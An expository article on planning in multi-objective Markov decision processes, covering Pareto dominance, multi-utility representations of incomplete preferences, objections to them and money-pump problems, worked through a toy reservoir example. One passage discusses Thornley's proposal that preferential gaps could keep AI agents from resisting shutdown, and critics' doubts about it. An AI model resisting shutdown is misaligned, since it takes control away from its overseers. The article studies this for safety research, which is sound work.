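# Pareto-Optimal Planning in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes as a Model of Agents with Incomplete Preferences

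## Sequential decisions with several rewards and no exchange rate

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Engineers and computer scientists use it to control robots, power systems and water supplies, and medical researchers use it to plan long courses of treatment. In the standard model, each step yields one number, the reward, and the best plan is the one with the highest average total. A multi-objective Markov decision process yields a list of numbers at each step, one for each objective, with no exchange rate between them. Some plans still beat others by doing at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, but many pairs of plans stay unranked because each plan does better on a different objective.

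An agent that ranks plans only in this way has what philosophers and economists call incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it prefers neither but does not treat them as equal. People disagree about whether such an agent could pursue goals competently through long sequences of decisions. Research on multi-objective planning can help answer this question, because researchers have built working planners that use this kind of partial ranking and have studied how much computation they need.

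### One reward

Water reservoirs are a standard case of conflicting goals. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes operators who want electricity, water for farms and protection from floods, but cannot maximize all three at once. A toy reservoir with invented numbers is enough to define the model.

The *states* are the situations the operator can face, here a full or a low reservoir. The *actions* are the operator's options in each state. When the reservoir is full, the operator can send the water mainly through the turbines, send it mainly into the irrigation canal, or hold it back. When it is low, the operator can only wait. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state. After either kind of release, rain refills the reservoir with probability 1/4; otherwise it is low at the next decision.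 Holding the water back always keeps the reservoir full. The *rewards* count only electricity for now, with 2.4 units for a turbine release, 0.8 for a canal release, and none for holding or waiting. The *horizon* is the number of decisions, here two, and the reservoir starts full.

A *policy* is a complete plan, a rule fixing what the operator does in every situation that may come up. To find the best one, work backwards. With one decision left, a full reservoir is worth 2.4 and a low one nothing. With two left, the turbines give 2.4 now plus a one-in-four chance of another 2.4, so 3 in expectation. The canal gives 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and holding gives 2.4. The operator should use the turbines both times. Richard Bellman introduced this backward method, value iteration, in the 1950s, and Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, write its general step as

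$$v_n(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{n-1}(s')\Big\},$$

where $v_n(s)$ is the best expected total from state $s$ with $n$ decisions left, and $v_0(s)=0$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma=1$ both seasons count equally; at $\gamma=0.9$ the turbine policy is worth 2.94 instead of 3. Problems with no last step need $\gamma<1$, or some other device, to keep the total finite. Notice that the maximum leaves a single number for each state, however many policies there are. That is most of the reason why ordinary planning is cheap.

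The best first move can depend on the horizon. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) gives the example of an office robot that handles coffee and mail. The robot earns 3 for every stage with no coffee request outstanding and 1 for every stage with no mail waiting. Mail delivery always succeeds, but coffee delivery succeeds only 30% of the time. With two decisions left and both jobs still to do, the robot should pick up the mail, which has an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for coffee. With three decisions left, coffee is better, with an expected reward of 2.43 compared with 2, because the robot gets two attempts to deliver it.

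That plan also depends on the 3 and the 1. Somebody had to decide that a stage without a coffee request is worth three stages without waiting mail. If they had set the ratio at one to one, the robot with three decisions left should have gone for the mail.

### Several rewards

Some researchers think that a ratio of this kind is always available. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) trace this view to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. They reply that converting several rewards into one can be impossible, infeasible or undesirable. For example, a transport authority may have to plan before it knows next month's price for pollution credits, or a new train line may spoil a view whose value nobody can quantify or a committee cannot agree on.

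So give irrigation its own entry. A turbine release in the toy reservoir now yields (2.4, 0.8), with electricity first and irrigation second. A canal release yields (0.8, 2.4), and holding and waiting yield (0, 0). The states, actions and probabilities stay as they were. The expected total of a policy becomes a *value vector*, a list of expected totals with one number for each objective. For policy $\pi$ over a horizon of $H$ decisions, without discounting, the entry for objective $i$ is

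$$V_i^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_{i,t}\;\Big|\;\pi\Big].$$

There are three choices at the first decision and three at the second if the reservoir is full, which makes nine policies.

| First decision | Second decision, if full | Value vector | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines | Turbines | (3, 1) | undominated |
| Turbines | Canal | (2.6, 1.4) | undominated |
| Canal | Turbines | (1.4, 2.6) | undominated |
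| Canal | Canal | (1, 3) | undominated |
| Turbines | Hold | (2.4, 0.8) | dominated |
| Hold | Turbines | (2.4, 0.8) | dominated |
| Canal | Hold | (0.8, 2.4) | dominated |
| Hold | Canal | (0.8, 2.4) | dominated |
| Hold | Hold | (0, 0) | dominated |

The last column uses *Pareto dominance*. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\pi\succ\pi' \iff V_i^{\pi}\ge V_i^{\pi'}\ \text{for all } i,\ \text{ and } V_j^{\pi}>V_j^{\pi'}\ \text{for some } j.$$

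Holding first and then using the turbines is a mistake however one values power relative to crops, since the turbine-only policy gives more of both. A policy that no available policy dominates is *undominated*, or Pareto-optimal. The value vectors of all such policies make up the *undominated set*, which much of the literature calls the Pareto front. In this example, the set has four members.

With a single reward and a fixed horizon, a planner can choose optimally using only the current state and the number of decisions left. With several rewards, as Hayes and colleagues note, D. J. White showed in 1982 that a planner can do better by also using other information, such as the rewards already received.

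### Unranked is not equal

Call the turbine-only policy A, with value (3, 1), and the canal-only policy B, with value (1, 3). Neither dominates the other, but they are not equal either, as the *small-improvement test* shows. Suppose better maintenance turns A into A+, with value (3.1, 1.1). A+ dominates A, so if A and B were equal, A+ would also be better than B. But A+ delivers only 1.1 units of irrigation against B's 3, so A+ and B are unranked too.

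By contrast, an operator who simply adds the two numbers is indifferent between A and B, which both score 4, but prefers A+, which scores 4.2. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses the term *preferential gap* for a lack of preference that can survive such an improvement, as it does under Pareto dominance. No single utility number per option can represent a gap because, as Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, A and A+ would both have to equal B while A+ was greater than A. One alternative is a set of utility functions that must all agree before the agent has a preference. In the reservoir, the two objectives serve as those functions.

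Under Pareto dominance, two options can remain unranked even after a very large improvement in one reward. Raising A's electricity from 3 to 1,000 leaves it unranked against B, because A still has less irrigation, but raising its irrigation from 1 to 3 makes A dominate B. By contrast, a person torn between two jobs can usually choose once one of them offers a large enough raise.

The test comes from the theory of preference and value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of it in Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and an explicit version in a 1958 discussion by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. In the best-known case, from Joseph Raz, a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Some philosophers resist the conclusion, arguing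 that one career may be better even if the person cannot tell which, or that "better" may be vague, like "bald", so that it is indeterminate which career is better. These objections are serious for human values but have little force against the reservoir agent, because its ranking rule is explicit and makes "A+ is better than B" plainly false.

In the planning literature, Roijers and colleagues assume that someone eventually collapses the value vectors into a single utility, if only implicitly, before anyone carries out a policy. On their reading, pairs are unranked because the planner does not yet know enough about the user's preferences, which are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences has no further ranking to discover. The dominance checks are the same in both cases, so results about computing undominated policies carry over to such agents, but the advice about how to choose among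 those policies may not.

This matters in practice because Thornley proposes preferential gaps as a way to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap between any earlier shutdown and any later one would not give anything up to change the date. Critics suspect that such agents would plan badly or would not keep their preferential gaps. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that systems with incomplete preferences tend to make commitments that complete those preferences, while Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, denies that the gaps lead agents into dominated strategies.

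### What ordinary planning costs

A claim that an agent cannot plan tractably needs a baseline. The natural one is an agent with complete preferences and a single reward that faces the same states, actions, probabilities and horizon. Incomplete preferences account for added computation only to the extent that this second agent can plan without it.

When the description of a problem lists every state, the second agent has an easy time. Boutilier and colleagues put one round of value iteration at about $|S|^2|A|$ operations, for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. A thousand states and ten actions come to ten million operations per decision, which is trivial for a computer. For discounted problems without a last step, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, explain that linear programming finds an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning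 that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. They also warned that the algorithms with this guarantee ran very slowly in practice. Faster exact methods have since appeared. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give a randomised one with an expected running time of

$$\tilde{O}\Big(\big(S^2A+S^{3.5}\big)\log\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

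where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is here the total number of actions across all states, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors in $A$.

Although the problem can be solved in polynomial time, some algorithms for it take much longer. Howard's policy iteration (1960) evaluates the current policy and then switches every state at once to the action that looks best. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) built deterministic problems with at most two actions per state on which this method steps through policies like a binary counter, taking a number of rounds exponential in the number of states. Dantzig's rule, which changes only the state with the largest gain before evaluating the policy again, takes polynomial time on the same class of problems. With several rewards, too, an exponential running time for one algorithm would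 not show that the task itself is hard.

A horizon of one million takes seven digits to write, but value iteration then runs for a million rounds. Balaji and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem is EXPTIME-complete when running time is measured against the length of the written number, which rules out any polynomial-time method. This difficulty disappears if the horizon grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem. A fair comparison should therefore measure running time against the number of decisions, and include how much computation each extra decision adds for either agent.

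The number of states makes planning even harder. A world described by $n$ yes-or-no features has $2^n$ states, so thirty features give more than a billion. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, report that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXPTIME-complete when the input lists features instead of states. If plans may take only polynomially many steps, the problem is still PSPACE-complete, so it probably can't be solved in polynomial time. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) reports that an optimal policy may need exponential space even in compact notation. All of these difficulties arise with a single reward, so if an agent with incomplete preferences fails on a world of thirty features, that counts against incompleteness only if an agent with complete preferences would have succeeded.

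### Three tasks

The question of whether such an agent "can plan" covers three tasks that may differ greatly in difficulty. One is to find a single undominated policy. In the reservoir example, this requires no new method. Planning for electricity alone, as in the single-reward version, gives the turbine-only policy. No other policy yields as much as 3 units of electricity, so none can dominate it.

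Another task is to list every undominated policy, or at least every value vector in the undominated set. Most multi-objective planners are designed to do this. Roijers and colleagues concede that finding the whole set takes more computation than finding one optimal policy for known prices, but note that the transport authority needs to do it only once, in advance, and can then look up the right policy whenever prices change. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) similarly argues that a user who has the full front can switch to a different trade-off without solving the problem again.

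Roijers and colleagues place a selection phase between planning and execution, in which a user or a committee picks a policy from the list. If an agent has real preferential gaps, its preferences rule out the five dominated reservoir policies but don't rank the other four, so it has to choose some other way, perhaps by a lottery or a fixed rule. If the rule is to carry out the first undominated policy found, the agent doesn't need the list.

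## When Pareto dominance is an incomplete preference

A theorem from economics shows that Pareto dominance is close to the general case of incomplete preference. This matters because results about multi-objective planners would be of limited interest if Pareto dominance were just one peculiar kind among many. The theorem concerns preferences that satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory except completeness, the axiom that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent. Every such preference ranks options by unanimity among some set of utility functions, as Pareto dominance does with the objectives.

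### The multi-utility theorem

Expected utility theory deals with preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. In the standard version, an agent that satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by the average of a single utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, already found it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealisation (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*).

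Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that without completeness, a single function can still give a higher average to p than to q whenever the agent prefers p. If a lottery maximises that average, the agent prefers no other available lottery to it. But the function also ranks pairs that the agent does not rank, so we can't tell from it which pairs those are. In the reservoir, the sum of electricity and irrigation is such a function. It is higher for every dominating policy, but it also makes the turbine-only policy A, at (3, 1), equal to the canal-only policy B, at (1, 3), although neither dominates the other. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, describes such a function as extending the preference without characterising it.

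To describe the gaps as well, one needs a set of functions. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the theorem for a finite number of outcomes, and credit it to work by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells in 1998 and by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok in 2004. Write $p\succsim q$ for "p is at least as good as q". The theorem uses four axioms:

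- Reflexivity: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if $p\succsim q$ and $q\succsim r$, then $p\succsim r$.
- Independence: $p\succsim q$ exactly when $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r\succsim \alpha q+(1-\alpha)r$, for any third lottery $r$ and any probability $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same thing into both sides makes no difference.
- Continuity: if $p_n\succsim q_n$ all the way along two converging sequences of lotteries, the same holds for their limits.

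A preference satisfies all four if and only if there is a set $U$ of utility functions such that, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

$$p\succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x)\ \ge\ \sum_x q(x)\,u(x)\quad\text{for every } u\in U.$$

This is a *multi-utility representation*. The preference is complete exactly when one function is enough.

Any set of utility functions produces a preference of this kind. Mixing $r$ into both lotteries, for instance, preserves the preference because it adds the same amount to both sides of every inequality. The proof that every such preference comes from a set of functions is geometric. For each pair with $p\succsim q$, the difference $p-q$ lists the change in each outcome's probability. The axioms imply that the directions of these differences fill a closed convex cone, a wedge-shaped region that includes its boundary. Any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces,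 and each half-space corresponds to a utility function, because $p-q$ lies in the half-space exactly when the function's average is at least as high under $p$ as under $q$.

Different sets of functions can describe the same preference. The preference stays the same if one multiplies a function by a positive factor, adds a constant to it, or expands the set with weighted averages of functions already in it. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ both favour p, so does $\tfrac12u_1+\tfrac12u_2$, so including this average never rules out a preference on which the other functions agree.

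We can think of $U$ as a committee in which every member has a veto. *Multiperson utility* (Baucells and Shapley, 2008) studies actual coalitions of this kind, which have incomplete preferences even though each member's preferences are complete. Under the theorem, however, the functions in $U$ may also belong to a single agent.

### From rewards to utilities and back

To apply the theorem to planning, let an outcome be a history, the full record of states and actions. A policy is then a lottery over histories. Using the turbines first and the canal second gives two possible histories. With probability 3/4 the reservoir runs low after the first release and the totals are (2.4, 0.8). With probability 1/4 rain refills it and the totals are (3.2, 3.2). The expected totals are (2.6, 1.4), which is this policy's value vector in the table of nine policies.

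Let $U$ contain one function per objective, where $u_i(h)$ is the total reward of type $i$ along history $h$. The average of $u_i$ under a policy $\pi$ is $V_i^\pi$ by definition, so a strict preference under the theorem is exactly Pareto dominance. Two policies are equal when their value vectors coincide, as with turbines-then-hold and hold-then-turbines, both at (2.4, 0.8). They are unranked when each does better on some objective. This equivalence requires only that the rewards add up and that the agent cares about expected totals.

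Conversely, suppose an agent has incomplete preferences over whole histories, described by a finite list of utility functions $u_1,\dots,u_k$. Let the reward be zero until the history $h$ is complete, and then let it be the vector $(u_1(h),\dots,u_k(h))$. Each policy's value vector is then its list of expected utilities, so a Pareto planner ranks policies just as the agent does.

Rewards in a Markov decision process may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, so a function that depends on earlier events requires more states. Suppose the farmers grow an orchard that survives only if canal water arrives in both seasons, and one of the agent's functions is 1 if the orchard survives and 0 if it dies. The planner then has to distinguish a full reservoir after a canal release from a full reservoir after a turbine release, and it has to split the states until each one includes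 the history so far. At the second decision, the two original states become five (turbines then full, turbines then low, canal then full, canal then low, hold then full). By the tenth decision, there are $3^9=19{,}683$ histories in which the reservoir never runs low, and more in which it does.

Many utilities depend on less than the whole history. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) note in *It's a matter of timescale* that planners usually handle non-linear utilities by adding the reward accrued so far to the state. If the reservoir agent's functions depend only on the final totals of electricity and irrigation, the planner only needs to add the number of releases of each kind. At the tenth decision there are 55 possible pairs of counts, so there are at most 110 states. For the orchard, adding one yes-or-no entry to the state would be enough.

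An agent with complete preferences and the single goal of saving the orchard has to remember the same things, so none of this extra memory is due to incompleteness.

### When the functions exist

A planner that starts from a reward vector already has its $U$, so whether one exists is a question only for someone who starts from a preference and wants to turn it into rewards. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2025) settles this for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, answering a question that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had left open. Every preference that satisfies the axioms has a representation if the set of all outcomes is finite or countably infinite, but some have none if it is uncountable. McCarthy and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in a more abstract setting, where the continuity axiom is always necessary for a representation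 but is sufficient only under further conditions.

Finite problems cause no difficulty, because finitely many states, actions and decisions give finitely many histories. Problems without a last step have uncountably many. For these, *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) has an earlier theorem that is more useful. It covers outcomes that form a compact metric space, roughly a bounded space with no missing points. Endless histories over finitely many states and actions form such a space if two histories count as close when they agree for a long time. Discounted totals vary continuously over this space, because a difference in the distant future hardly affects them. The theorem requires a stronger continuity axiom, which excludes Leonetti's problem cases.

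The theorem does not guarantee that $U$ is finite, but a reward vector has finitely many entries. Danan and colleagues cite an additional finiteness axiom, from a 2002 paper by Dubra and Ok, that characterizes the preferences for which a finite $U$ is enough.

### Average totals or single runs

A value vector is an average over everything that might happen, but some plans are carried out only once. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, give the example of a town that must choose between building a gas plant and adding batteries to its solar farms. It will build only one of them, once, so it may care about the whole range of possible results. They illustrate the difference with two lotteries over pairs of rewards:

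| | Possible results | Average vector | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | (4, 3) or (2, 3), each with probability 0.5 | (3, 3) | 18 | 19 |
| Lottery 2 | (1, 3) with probability 0.9, (10, 2) with probability 0.1 | (1.9, 2.9) | 12.02 | 19.4 |

The utility function is $u(x)=x_1^2+x_2^2$, which rises with both rewards. Lottery 1 dominates lottery 2 because it has the higher average reward on each objective. Yet an agent that averages $u$ over runs prefers lottery 2, because squaring makes the rare 10 very valuable. An agent may therefore prefer a policy that a Pareto planner has discarded.

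The multi-utility theorem is about average utility, the last column, where each function in $U$ is applied to an outcome before averaging. The Pareto order on expected vectors fits the theorem because its functions are simple totals, for which the order of these two steps doesn't matter. Adding $x_1^2+x_2^2$ to $U$ as a third objective represents an agent that also cares about this quantity. The lotteries become (3, 3, 19) and (1.9, 2.9, 19.4), and neither dominates the other. Representing an agent that knows only that its utility rises with each reward would take many more functions. For such cases, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues propose comparing the chances of exceeding each level of reward instead of the averages. That test doesn't rank the lotteries either, because only lottery 2 can yield more than 4 of the first reward, but lottery 1 is far more likely to yield more than 1.

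The theorem does not cover an agent that applies a non-linear function to the average vector. Suppose the reservoir operator judges each policy by the smaller entry of its value vector. Then A and B both score 1. A coin flip between them has the value vector (2, 2) and scores 2, so the operator strictly prefers it to either policy. This violates independence, which implies that a coin flip between two equally good policies is no better than either one. Much of the planning literature allows users to choose from the Pareto front in this way. Their choices are still undominated, but the ranking they are based on isn't an expected-utility preference over histories.

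Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can involve several of these timescales. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks with different levels of toxic exposure, every day for a month. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, the month's total does another kind of harm, and the average over many months does a third. Standard methods apply the utility function at only one of these timescales. The first two kinds of harm are functions of a single month's history, so the theorem covers them, and even their sum can be a single entry in the reward vector. The third is not, but the theorem would cover it too if several years were treated as one long run. This would make the horizon much longer and give the agent more to remember.

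### Cake, apples and oranges

The philosopher Kangyu Wang denies that Pareto methods capture incomplete preferences at all. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) calls choices across a preferential gap "hard choices" and argues that current AI agents cannot recognise them. One of Wang's objections is that Pareto methods leave too much unranked. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake serve different objectives, so neither dominates the other, but nobody finds the choice hard.

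This is a good objection to treating the raw objectives as the agent's utility functions, but the theorem doesn't require that. A weighted sum $wV_1+(1-w)V_2$ is also an expected utility, and the plain Pareto order amounts to unanimity among all such sums with $w$ from 0 to 1. The extremes cause the problem, because at $w=0$ the first objective has no weight. Restricting $w$ to the range from 1/4 to 3/4 avoids this, since one unit of the first objective is then worth between a third of a unit and three units of the second.

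| Comparison | At $w=1/4$ | At $w=3/4$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) against (0, 1) | 2.5 against 0.75 | 7.5 against 0.25 | (10, 0) is better |
| (3, 1) against (1, 3) | 1.5 against 2.5 | 2.5 against 1.5 | unranked |

Checking the two ends of the range is enough because each weighted sum is linear in $w$. Pareto dominance alone would have left both pairs unranked. Narrowing the range of weights also removes an oddity of the reservoir agent, which could not rank A above B no matter how much electricity A produced. With the new weights, (7, 1) ranks above (1, 3), though (6.9, 1) and (1, 3) are still unranked.

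The planner itself doesn't change. Replace each reward vector $(r_1,r_2)$ by

$$\big(\tfrac14r_1+\tfrac34r_2,\ \ \tfrac34r_1+\tfrac14r_2\big)$$

and run the same Pareto method on the new rewards. A turbine release, formerly (2.4, 0.8), now pays (1.2, 2), and a canal release pays (2, 1.2). The four undominated policies all survive, because their old totals all add up to 4, and any range with weights on both sides of 1/2 leaves such policies unranked. With more objectives the list can grow. If three weights must each lie between 0.2 and 0.5 and add up to 1, the permitted region is a hexagon, so three objectives turn into six.

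In their practical guide, Hayes and colleagues recommend something similar because the full Pareto front is often too large. They advise planners to collect whatever they know about the user's utility before deciding which policies to compute. Wang's own remedy is also similar, an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights, in which the agent prefers one option to another only when all the models rank it higher. This is a multi-utility representation with a narrowed $U$. Wang contrasts it with robust optimisation, which uses a continuous range of weights and assumes that one of them is correct. That assumption matters philosophically, but two models at the ends of a range produce the same ranking as the whole range.

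The cake objection still partly applies. Somebody has to choose 1/4 and 3/4, and a person who finds a fifty-fifty weighting arbitrary may find these limits arbitrary too. They also create a sharp boundary at 7 units of electricity, where human judgement is probably blurred. With any fixed range of weights, enough cake outweighs anything. Representing a person who thinks no amount of cake could do so requires a different kind of preference.

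Wang also argues that Pareto methods cannot distinguish hard choices from ties. A consumer might choose between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, so both are Pareto-optimal whether the consumer is indifferent between them (a tie) or has a preferential gap (a hard choice). We therefore cannot determine which it is from a list of Pareto-optimal bundles.

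Whether this matters depends on what the Pareto order is used for. In one of Wang's examples, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers and recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances. They then plotted the trade-offs for policymakers. A policymaker could be indifferent between two of the points, torn between them, or certain that one is better. Here the order describes the objectives, not the policymaker's preferences, and Wang is right that it doesn't show which of these is true.

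If the Pareto order is the agent's preference, ties and gaps are easy to tell apart, since only options with identical value vectors are tied. There is therefore a gap between the two bundles of fruit. A consumer who is indifferent between them has a different $U$, containing a single function that gives both bundles the same score. This difference is hard to see from a list of undominated policies alone, but it is clear from the dominance relation that produced the list.

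Wang adds that the idea of an optimum conflicts with incommensurability. That is true if "optimal" means at least as good as every alternative. But a policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative beats it, and an agent with incomplete preferences can search for such policies as well as any other agent. The objection therefore supports only caution about evidence, because the same program could also serve a user with complete preferences. We need to know how a system chooses among the policies it finds before calling it an agent with incomplete preferences.

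### Preferences outside the model

Some incomplete preferences satisfy all the axioms but need infinitely many functions. With two objectives, a range of permitted weights needs only the functions at its two endpoints. With three, the permitted weights might form a disc, and every point on its edge then adds a function that the others cannot replace. Evren notes that $U$ can be infinite even when there are only finitely many prizes, and compares finding the best lotteries to finding the Pareto frontier of a society with infinitely many members. A planner could approximate the disc with a many-sided polygon. A polygon inside the disc drops some functions, so the planner would rank a few pairs that the agent leaves unranked. A polygon around the disc adds functions, so the planner would fail to rank some pairs that the agent does rank.

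Strict priorities break the continuity axiom. Suppose an operator puts flood safety first and uses electricity only to break ties. With outcomes written as (safety, electricity), compare a sure (0, 100) with a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability $\alpha$ and (0, 0) otherwise. The operator prefers the lottery for every positive $\alpha$, however small, because it offers some extra safety, but prefers the sure outcome at $\alpha=0$. No set of real-valued utility functions can produce this jump, and McCarthy and colleagues point out that even a weaker continuity axiom of Aumann's excludes such rankings. This does limited harm to planning, because the operator's favourite policy is still undominated and therefore on the Pareto planner's list. However, the Pareto order leaves it unranked against policies that the operator would reject at once.

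The independence axiom is more controversial, because it commits the agent to preferences between gambles whose prizes it cannot rank. For example, A+ at (3.1, 1.1) and B+ at (1.1, 3.1) are slight improvements on the two reservoir policies, A and B. One coin-flip gamble gives A on heads and B on tails, and another gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails. Their expected vectors are (2, 2) and (2.1, 2.1), so the Pareto agent prefers the second. But it also knows that however the coin lands, it will not prefer the second gamble's prize to the first's. Some philosophers conclude that an agent need not prefer the second gamble before the coin is flipped.

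Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it may not, because the second gamble gives the same chances of better prizes. They reject the appeal to what the agent will think later. Someone choosing between A+ on heads with A on tails and the reverse knows that they will have a preference after the flip, yet they should be indifferent now. Their positive argument starts from the claim that nobody should care whether an apple comes on heads and poison on tails or the other way round, and the same goes for an orange and poison. Using transitivity and the principle that one can ignore states in which two gambles give the same prize, they derive the same indifference for apples and oranges. The agent therefore doesn't care which way round it gets A and B, and improving both prizes must make the gamble better.

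A related dispute is about *Negative Dominance*, the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if some prize in the first is better than some prize in the second. Francis and Gustafsson imagine a choice between a sure job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, and a coin flip between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The coin flip averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the sure job is better on both counts for someone who values money and vacation linearly. That person may still be unable to rank the sure job against either of the other two. A Pareto agent violates Negative Dominance in the same way, since it prefers a sure (2.1, 2.1) to a coin flip between A and B.

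Others prefer to keep Negative Dominance. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) develops a consistent theory of incomplete preferences that includes it but weakens the independence axiom. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use the conflict to argue against incomparability itself. They show that, given plausible background assumptions, incomparability makes a weak form of Negative Dominance incompatible with the attractive principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

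A planner that averages totals assumes that the agent values its objectives linearly, and for such an agent Francis and Gustafsson's job example is convincing. An agent that accepts Negative Dominance would have to reject some of the planner's rankings, and results about undominated policies would not automatically apply to it. The issue doesn't arise for deterministic policies in a world without chance. It also doesn't arise for the five dominated policies in the reservoir table, because for each of those five, another policy yields at least as much of both goods in every run and more of both when rain refills the reservoir.

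## Why acceptable choices at each step can add up to a dominated plan

The comparisons so far have been between complete policies, which settle every choice before the first decision. An agent can also choose one step at a time, rejecting an option only when something better is available at that step. This works with a single reward, as long as the agent values each option by everything it leads to, but it can fail when preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for cases where a series of choices serves a person badly even though each one seemed well suited to that person's concerns.

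### Two trades and a loss

Let A now stand for a bundle worth (3, 0) and B for one worth (0, 3). The agent starts with A and may swap it for B. If it does, it may then swap B for A−, which is worth (2, 0). The outcome of each swap is certain, and the agent has three possible plans.

| Plan | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | (3, 0) | undominated |
| Swap once and keep B | (0, 3) | undominated |
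| Swap twice | (2, 0) | dominated by keeping A |

A and B are unranked, so the agent may swap A for B. B and A− are also unranked, so it may then swap B for A−. It ends up with less of the first good than it started with and has gained nothing in return. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−, so it would stop after the first swap.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* classes it as non-forcing, because the agent's preferences permit the swaps but don't require them. In a forcing pump, the preferences require trades that lead to a sure loss. Petersen shows that, under certainty, even an agent with no foresight avoids forcing pumps if its preferences are *Suzumura consistent*, meaning that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons includes a strict preference. Pareto dominance never produces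 such a cycle.

This is limited reassurance, because permitted losses can accumulate. From (2, 0) the agent may move to (0, 2), then to (1, 0), then to (0, 1), and so on towards (0, 0), without accepting an option worse than the one it holds. Narrowing the range of weights, which dealt with the cake objection, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the weight on the first objective must lie between 1/4 and 3/4, B scores 2.25 to A−'s 0.5 at one end of the range and 0.75 to A−'s 1.5 at the other, so the agent may still make the second swap.

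An agent with a small amount of memory can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it may keep B but may not take A−. However, this rule doesn't work when chance is involved.

### A loss that no single run reveals

Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to X or Y. At X it can choose (10, 0) or (0, 1), and at Y it can choose (1, 0) or (0, 10). Neither option dominates the other at either place. Choosing one option for each place gives four policies.

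| Choice at X | Choice at Y | Value vector | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (1, 0) | (5.5, 0) | undominated |
| (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) | undominated |
| (0, 1) | (0, 10) | (0, 5.5) | undominated |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | dominated by (5, 5) |

An agent that takes the small prize whether it reaches X or Y gets, on average, a tenth of what it could have had on each objective. Remembering the options it turned down doesn't help, because at X it turned down (10, 0), which doesn't dominate (0, 1), and in that run it never reaches Y.

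The agent also cannot avoid the loss by refusing options that belong only to bad policies, because each of the two choices is part of a good policy and only their combination is a mistake. An agent that concentrates on the second objective would take (0, 1) at X and (0, 10) at Y, and one that concentrates on the first would take (1, 0) at Y.

Such combinations become harder to avoid by chance as the number of places grows. Suppose there are ten places like X and ten like Y, all equally likely. A policy that takes the small prize at one or more X places and one or more Y places is dominated, because reversing one choice of each kind adds nine units of each reward across the two places. Only 2,047 of the 1,048,576 possible policies are undominated, so an agent that chose arbitrarily at each place would have about a 1 in 500 chance of following one of them.

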